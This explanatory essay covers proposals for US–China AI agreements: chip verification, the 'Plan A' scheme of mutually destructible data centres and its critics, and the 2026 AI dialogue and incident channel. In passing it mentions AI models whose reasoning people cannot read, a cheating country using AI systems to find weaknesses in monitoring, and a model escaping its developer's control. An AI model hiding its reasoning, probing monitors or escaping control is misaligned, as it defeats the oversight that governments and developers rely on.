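### Checking alone, or limits built into the chips

Under an agreement that relies on checking alone, the processors report what the chips are doing but don't restrict them. If one country cheats, the other can respond as soon as it finds out, so the cheating country's chance of winning stays closer to 50 per cent. But both countries have unrestricted chips ready to use, so a fast and dangerous race could start at once if the agreement collapsed.

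Alternatively, the chips themselves could block banned work. The main powers would all have to sign any change to the rules, and each version would expire after a few months so that nobody could keep using an old one. A new government could not then simply decide to start racing. But a country that secretly found a way around the limits could use its own chips freely while its rival's stayed locked, and it might keep its rival's chips locked by refusing to sign a change to the rules. Its chance of winning could then be well above 74 per cent. Such flaws might be rare, but a country could search for one in secret and break the agreement only after finding it.

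For this reason Aarne and Petrie think that checking alone would probably be more stable, if inspectors could detect cheating quickly. They make an exception for the case where a few hours of unrestricted computing could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, because its rival would have no time to respond. In April 2025 they considered that case unlikely.

Either system works only if both countries trust the processors. Each country could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

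The draft treaty relies mainly on verification, so it does fairly well on this test for chips. If China caught the United States training a banned model in a known data centre, it could restart its own training within days. The treaty does much worse for research. A country that secretly kept improving its algorithms would need few extra chips, and could use its legal data centres at full power once the treaty ended. A rival that had complied and disbanded its research teams would have to start again with old methods.

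This advantage would grow every year. If the secret team improved its algorithms as fast as the whole field has recently, after five years its chips could do the work of 243 times as many chips running the old algorithms. A small team would surely be slower, but even at a third of that pace its chips could do the work of about six times as many.

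## Plan A: a slowdown with data centres each side can destroy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published a plan that is almost the opposite of the draft treaty on research and chips. Under it, developers would publish their research, and countries would keep building data centres, but in places where a rival could destroy them.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

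### From declared chips to superintelligence

The plan has six main steps:

1. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are, and inspectors watch the few factories that make new ones. Sales records help them trace chips that nobody has declared. Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect.
2. Developers stop training new models while the two governments install monitoring equipment and negotiate the rules.
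3. Training resumes, but companies must publish their methods and a live record of their research. Customers' conversations and the models' weights stay private.
4. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on what AI may be able to do. Companies elsewhere catch up, because they can read how the leaders train their models.
5. In the mid-2030s everyone stops at AI that matches the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
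6. Around 2040, if researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, governments let AI systems control such things as nuclear weapons, and those systems go on to develop superintelligence. If the problem is still unsolved, the pause continues.

Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others allow, but there is no world regulator. AI development would still be fast, though slower than in an unrestricted race. In the story, the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to doubling once a year, and by 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

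Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains why the authors don't want a longer delay. Their main reason is that they doubt the deal would last. They expect to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and think a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. But they also expect chips and algorithms to improve until a few scattered computers could train a dangerous system, and no agreement could then be verified.

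### Why the plan keeps building data centres

Plan A relies mainly on more compute, rather than new algorithms, to improve AI. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and any secret project can copy a published one, whereas inspectors can count chips and soldiers can destroy them.

Extra compute would also let developers choose designs that are safer but less efficient. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can check. A more efficient design might reason in a form nobody could read. The two countries could ban that design and accept lower efficiency. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, Kokotajlo expects that a year or two of new data centres would make up the difference.

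Publishing research should also reduce the reward for inventing new methods, since competitors could copy them at once. But according to a comment in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one author has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Publication also helps secret projects that break the agreement, which by one author's rough estimate could use 38 per cent of the progress made in legal ones. Isolating the auditors inside the laboratories would cut this to 7 per cent, but outsiders would then learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe.

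### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more compute to race with than when they signed it. Under Plan A, each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

One method is to design new American and Chinese chips so that they stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the other country. Engineers might find a way around this, so Plan A adds a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States.

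The locations are meant to let each side destroy the other's data centres without a war. To destroy an American data centre in northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington. But it could send troops to one in Mongolia, which the United States could not defend. The American staff would destroy the chips before the troops arrived, so China could not use them and neither side would need to bomb the site. If the sites were further from the rival's border, the two countries might fight over them, one might keep its own, or each might decide that destroying the other's was too much trouble.

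Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips out of its rival's reach. The relative sizes of the two reserves would reflect the balance between the countries before the deal. The reserves could also hold models built with costly safety measures, and chips that can run only those models.

Like the ABM Treaty, this arrangement requires both countries to stay vulnerable deliberately. It also resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as Dan Hendrycks complained in the AI Futures Project's discussion, and it was agreed that his earlier paper would be credited. Plan A goes further by specifying where the data centres go and giving both sides something to return to after the data centres are destroyed.

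### How much faster a race would be

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulated compute to firewood stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows to k times its starting level, the explosion would be about k^0.7 times as fast.

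In the story, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take with more compute, if it would have taken a year in 2030. The last column gives the time if a tenth of that year is waiting that compute cannot shorten.

| Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up by the estimate | Time taken | Time taken if 10 per cent is unavoidable waiting |
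|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 73 days | 102 days |
| 100 times (2033) | 25 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 625 | 14 hours | 37 days |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips will not produce it sooner. The estimate of five times already allows for some diminishing returns, but applying it four times in a row is a large extrapolation, and the figure of 14 hours is probably far too short. Even so, 37 days would give governments much less time to react than a year, and Kokotajlo himself thinks that a one-year lead-up in 2029 might shrink to a month by 2033.

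Besides the problem of more compute, companies would publish methods that governments then judged too dangerous to use, and a cheat could start using all of them at once. The number of companies and countries able to start an intelligence explosion would also grow. As Forethought acknowledges, this matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent has much more reason to worry, because the plan could turn a fairly safe transition into a very dangerous one.

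### Catching a cheat in time

Both sides must be able to detect cheating before an intelligence explosion can finish. Kokotajlo points out that if auditors came once a month, a company could do as it liked for a month after each visit. Live research records would let rival companies and foreign governments notice a dangerous experiment almost immediately. Competitors would also have a reason to report it, while a lone auditor might accept the company's claim that the work was harmless.

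This depends on accurate records, which a cheat would presumably start by falsifying. Forethought worries that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment, work on several essential parts of the monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The plan allows about three years to install the monitoring worldwide.

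The rival must then act before the cheat can protect itself. The cheat might already have disabled the codes that keep its chips dependent on its rival, or it might fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few days. Forethought would ban each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. It also expects a cheat to copy its new models elsewhere before losing the chips. The plan would make network connections so slow that copying a model would take decades, but a cheat that has defeated the monitoring might have defeated this limit too. Researchers could also carry new ideas out in their heads.

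If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European project by itself, and would have to trust China to help.

### Why enforcement might fail

Forethought's main worry is that a country would not want to punish the other for cheating. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres in response, the United States would destroy China's, because otherwise China would be left to race alone. China would have good reason to expect this retaliation, which would discourage it from striking. Fear of retaliation would therefore restrain the country trying to enforce the agreement, whereas in nuclear deterrence it restrains the country that would start a war.

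Suppose the United States breaks the deal, and China would lose 1,000 if it ended up under American domination. Suppose also that destroying everyone's data centres would prevent this four times in five. China does better to destroy them only if the chance of domination is high enough to justify the cost to its own economy:

| Cost to China of losing its own data centres | China destroys if the chance of domination is above |
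|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
| 300 | 38% |
| 600 | 75% |
| More than 800 | Never |

Carrying out the threat would do more damage every year as the economy came to rely on AI. A side that cheated could also rebuild quickly if it kept its chip factories and the robots that built them, so the plan would let its rival destroy those too. Forethought estimates that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Governments would be least willing to stop the explosion when it was fastest.

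Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be enormous but says that they should be. If destroying data centres did little harm, governments would threaten it in disputes over tariffs. He argues that they should do it only to prevent something worse, and that if they are not frightened enough to act, the danger is presumably tolerable. He also concedes that officials might approve something dangerous by mistake, which he calls his team's biggest concern. His argument holds only if governments judge the danger correctly, which they might have to do within days. But he is right that they would know more about a rival's research under Plan A than they do now.

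Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. The automatic penalties that Patell and Guest considered for a country that broke its promise of restraint carry the same danger.

### What each side would have left

The reserves determine who would be ahead if the threat were carried out. These are the shares of the world's compute that Forethought takes from the plan:

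| | Active compute in 2040 | Reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

The United States would have a little under twice as much compute as China before the destruction and ten times as much afterwards. If the reserves together matched all the compute that existed before the deal, each country would lose more than 99.9 per cent of the compute it had in 2040. The threat is meant to slow an intelligence explosion, and a loss of that size would slow it enormously.

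The change in shares means the threat would restrain China more than the United States. If China cheated, the United States could destroy both countries' data centres and come out relatively stronger. According to Forethought, China would have to weaken its own relative position to punish American cheating, and might prefer to join the race with the compute it had.

A larger Chinese reserve would make China's threat more believable, but it would leave the United States in a worse position than before the deal. The plan's division avoids this by letting each country keep its old share of compute.

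The reserves would restore only the balance in chips. China would keep all the published research, and probably much better chip-making technology than it has today. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then let it win a new race, and fears that a single dictator might rule the world. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

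### Limiting chips instead

Forethought would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, countries would need years to build the compute that Plan A would have left ready for use. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they could add data centres later but would find it very hard to destroy ones their citizens depended on.

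The disadvantage is that better algorithms would leak to secret projects and could not be taken back. Developers would also rely sooner on new kinds of model, whose reasoning people might be unable to read. Kokotajlo thinks existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new designs than on larger versions of old ones. He nevertheless calls Forethought's alternative very reasonable and says he would be happy with it.

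In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one reader went further and proposed dismantling the chip industry, including the factories that make its most advanced machines. The reader guessed that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much larger advantage if few other chips existed.

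Forethought's approach does better if the deal ends, because preventing a faster race doesn't require anyone to destroy their own economy. Whether it is safer overall depends mainly on how well governments can keep improved algorithms away from secret projects, and nobody knows that yet.

### How likely the deal is to fail

Plan A estimates that an agreement of this kind has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, or a steady risk of about 7 per cent a year. Friedman cites the more exact figure of 48 per cent from its analysis. The estimate is a judgement informed by a few arms control treaties, not a measured rate, and no earlier treaty put so much of its members' economies at risk.

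One author estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake development under the deal, or come close enough to force the other countries to speed up. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an author estimates a chance of about 10 per cent for a narrower outcome, that a secret project would match the best human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. The comment assumes that the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the rule in the table above, it would need about 11 years to make the progress those laboratories made in one. Published algorithms would shorten this.

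Plan A works through one case in detail, in which China hides a data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The data centre is assumed to have computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, compared with 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who still expects such a project to reach superintelligence quickly should worry even more about the leading laboratories, which could do it in months with their far greater compute. This is a good reply to people who prefer no deal, but it does little to reassure a government that has signed one and stopped its own work.

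If both ten-year estimates are right, the deal has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of avoiding both kinds of failure, depending on how likely they are to happen together. The author who gave the 20 per cent figure considers breakdown the greater danger, because it is much more likely and almost as bad. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

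### Settling disputes short of destruction

The plan describes in detail how countries would watch each other and destroy each other's data centres, but covers only briefly how they would settle disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI could be very valuable, but regulators rely on testing models before release, and those tests would be less informative if a model could later learn new skills. Chinese officials think the work is safe and American officials want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout at and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

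*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that agreements normally replace this kind of confrontation with rules. It says governments would want to know how they would resolve disputes before making their economies so vulnerable to each other. It also suggests that the lack of a way to resolve disputes is probably not an oversight, since any voting rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would give other countries the deciding vote.

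One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that published research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that governments would be less likely to sign without rules. The critic said governments would also worry that a rival might destroy their data centres for some other reason. For example, China might do so if its economy depended less on AI than America's, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

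The critic also shared Wildeford and Delaney's worry that a dangerous AI project gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. Kokotajlo expects governments to use tariffs and ordinary diplomacy in less serious cases. A stronger but still reversible response could be to withhold the codes that keep chips running. A country might do this to a single data centre for a week, for instance, and restore the codes once its rival stopped the disputed work. The two governments would need to agree on such steps beforehand, or the first step might look like the start of a wider destruction of data centres.

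### What the host countries would want

Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than countries with interests of their own. If the deal broke down, American troops might enter Canada and Chinese troops enter Mongolia to seize the data centres. Both governments would have to accept in advance that a much stronger neighbour might do this.

Kokotajlo replies that the plan could use other countries if these refused. He expects many to volunteer, because hosting data centres would bring money and influence. Mongolia has no AI industry and might otherwise have no say in how AI develops. It could ask to own some of the data centres, or to see what they were doing.

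Those concessions might well persuade a host, but they would also make the arrangement less stable. A host that controlled the site could threaten to destroy the chips too, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, so the two powers would have to worry about the host's disputes as well as their own. The data centres also have to be somewhere the rival can reach easily and the owner cannot defend, which limits the choice of site.

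Friedman also objects that the data centres, wherever they were, would be easy to destroy, unlike nuclear weapons on submarines, so a government that expected to lose them might rush to use them first. This is Fearon's problem of a first-strike advantage. The permission codes would make it worse if either side could shut down the other's chips in seconds, unless the victim could be sure of responding in the same way.

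### Whether both countries would sign

The plan would offer China access to American research and time to catch up. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, and that China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as a way to contain it. Better verification would not make a deal possible if no division of power was acceptable to both countries. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports similar doubts from other critics but notes that many past agreements looked impossible until circumstances changed.

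China might also see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead at about eight months and questions whether it will grow, since China leads in robots, electricity and many kinds of manufacturing. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time. Their leaders' interests may also differ from their countries' interests. One reader pointed out that Plan A could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of the officials who would have to approve it.

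Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. As a tentative example, he suggests requiring leading developers to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. If he is wrong about that, the United States would lose part of its lead before negotiations began, though returning to its old pace would be much easier than rebuilding a destroyed data centre.

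## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that people should take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or how much compute it uses. The draft treaty and Plan A, by contrast, would both require the two countries to limit what they build.

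### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the lack of progress on a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. The meeting focused on military uses of AI, but the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The mismatch was probably not the only problem. China also complained in Geneva about American restrictions on its access to technology, and a better-matched group of experts could not have lifted them.

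That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made this depend on the other doing the same. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy itself.

Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so they could protect their systems. None were Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

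The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards both governments announced the continuing dialogue and the incident channel. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had reached an understanding on military AI.

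### What each side says it agreed

In the entries below, the American wording for September comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The other American entries are Bessent's descriptions. The Chinese entry for November comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

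| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| September, dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| September, channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
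| November | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

The US and Chinese texts from September match almost word for word, but the US text uses "super intelligence" where the official Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far more capable than people.

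The governments have said little about how the channel would work. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but its fact sheet did not define an incident. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 17 November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

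It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication on AI risks, according to Xinhua, which did not report a separate session between officials. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

The military understanding is even vaguer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy the second version by ordering an attack and leaving every later decision to software. Xinhua's account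 of the meeting does not mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

A country that broke this understanding could react faster in battle, and its rival would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had approved a strike. The understanding may still hold if both armed forces distrust their own AI enough to keep people involved anyway. It would then work like the 2024 nuclear statement, but it would be a weaker commitment because it lacks the public endorsement that both governments gave that statement.

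### What a channel can do

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963, carried typed messages rather than calls. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between the two capitals had taken many hours. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

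The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, went further by setting rules of behaviour. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range and had sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks, including aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It gave the ships common signals and required warning of exercises that might endanger others. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

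Both arrangements made it less likely that a government would mistake an accident or a routine manoeuvre for the start of an attack. They could not stop deliberate acts, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over where foreign warships could sail.

AI could create many such misunderstandings. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. Suppose AI agents from country A break into B's power network, and B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A meant them to. Hitting back at once gains B 100 if the attack was deliberate, but loses it 60 if it was an accident, because B has started a needless conflict. B does better to retaliate whenever it thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is above 37.5 per cent, so at 50 per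 cent it will retaliate unless it gets further information.

Now suppose A can use the channel to explain what happened. If the break-in was an accident, A can always give a convincing account, backed by its technical records. If it was deliberate, A can fake such an account only half the time. After hearing a convincing account, B puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 33 per cent and does not attack. The channel helps even though A might be lying, but it would be useless if A could always fake the evidence. The two governments therefore need to decide beforehand what an alert should contain and who can check it.

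A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to take their calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has tended to suspend contact between the armed forces when relations are bad, which is when a channel matters most. Regular use for minor incidents might make a channel harder to abandon in a crisis.

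### Why the fear of a power shift remains

A communication channel lets governments correct mistakes, but a country can launch a preventive attack without being mistaken. In the worked example of countries A and B, B attacked because it correctly expected A to become much stronger, and perfect communication with A's government would not have changed that.

An honest alert could even add to the fear. If A reports that a model has escaped its developer's control, B also learns how capable A's models have become. Each government therefore has a reason to report minor incidents and stay silent about the ones that would reveal the most. A promise to report incidents would be easy to break, because the other side might never find out.

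The dialogue could do slightly more than the channel. If B overestimates A's lead or wrongly believes that A is taking no precautions, regular conversations between experts might correct the mistake, but they would not help if B's fears were accurate.

### The case for talking without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange in which the two sides don't trade concessions. They suggest beginning with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for and reduce these dangers. The two sides might discuss limits on development, but only after they had built some trust.

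Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". He argues that each country will take precautions only if it thinks they serve its own security, so the aim should be to help both take effective precautions. An accident in either country could harm the other. He writes that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

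Sheehan also thinks that officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder. American experts cannot take Chinese assurances on trust, but they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. In a trust game, where each side wants to hold back if the other does, such evidence could be enough to change what a country does.

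Parallel action would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. It covers the precautions that each country would take alone, but not those that would shrink its lead unless its rival took them too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, but thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. American policy supports this view. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

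### The case for a wider bargain

Others want the talks to produce commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander quote two such proposals and disagree with both. In one, Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and AI use by non-state groups. This would give the incident channel some of what the Incidents at Sea Agreement had and the hotline lacked, because each government would know which acts its rival considered dangerous and both would agree on what an alert meant.

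Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would go further and seek agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such agreements could slow a power shift, which a channel cannot do. But McGuire also favours tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and he would leave those controls out of the safety talks rather than offer China chips in exchange for constraints.

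A bargain could include chips, the most obvious thing that China might want and the United States can withhold. As countries did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China would accept restrictions in return for technology. The United States could license chips in yearly batches, for use in data centres that inspectors could visit, and stop the next batch if China broke its promises. China would have a continuing reason to comply if each year's licence was worth more to it than what it gave up by observing a safety limit, and if the United States could tell whether it was complying.

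In the same example, the deal could fail if Chinese factories improve until a year's licence is worth only 8. China would then do better to drop the limit, which it could do in a day. It would still have all the chips the United States had sold it, and those last for years.

### Export controls and the American lead

In November 2026 the most advanced American AI chip that China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which required a licence. Bessent called it a second-tier chip and said Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to build their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. By mid-July the government was also restricting an AI model, Anthropic's Mythos 5,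 to approved American users.

Weak demand for the H200 gives Washington little leverage in offering it. To obtain a serious concession, Washington would probably have to offer better chips, which it least wants China to have. Renting out computing power would be less risky than selling chips because the United States could cut off access immediately, but the November rules moved away from this option. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the United States should trade access soon, while China still values it, though it can wait if Bessent is right about how far behind China is.

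Critics of a trade have a good argument for keeping the US lead, even if they care mainly about safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while an equal rival may race out of fear. Selling chips to China could narrow the gap and take away that freedom to be careful. The chips can also have military uses, whatever the buyer promises. The Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump to make no strategic concessions at the September summit. Bessent has said that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

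Sheehan objects to the trade for a different reason. Making AI safe takes sustained effort by people who want to succeed, and he doubts that a government would do it properly as a half-hearted concession for chips. His argument is more convincing for research and testing than for limits on things inspectors could count, such as compute in a data centre, because a country can keep to those limits without believing in them.

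The American lead that critics want to protect might also frighten China into sabotage or an attack. Export controls that widen the lead make the future power shift larger, and the incident channel does not offset this. A government would have reason to accept a smaller lead if it thought such an attack was likely, but few officials in Washington seem to think it is.

Keeping chips and safety separate, as MacCarthy, Schonander, Sheehan and McGuire all recommend, is also difficult in practice because the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, where the two governments already exchange concessions on tariffs. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to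 settle the tariff truce.
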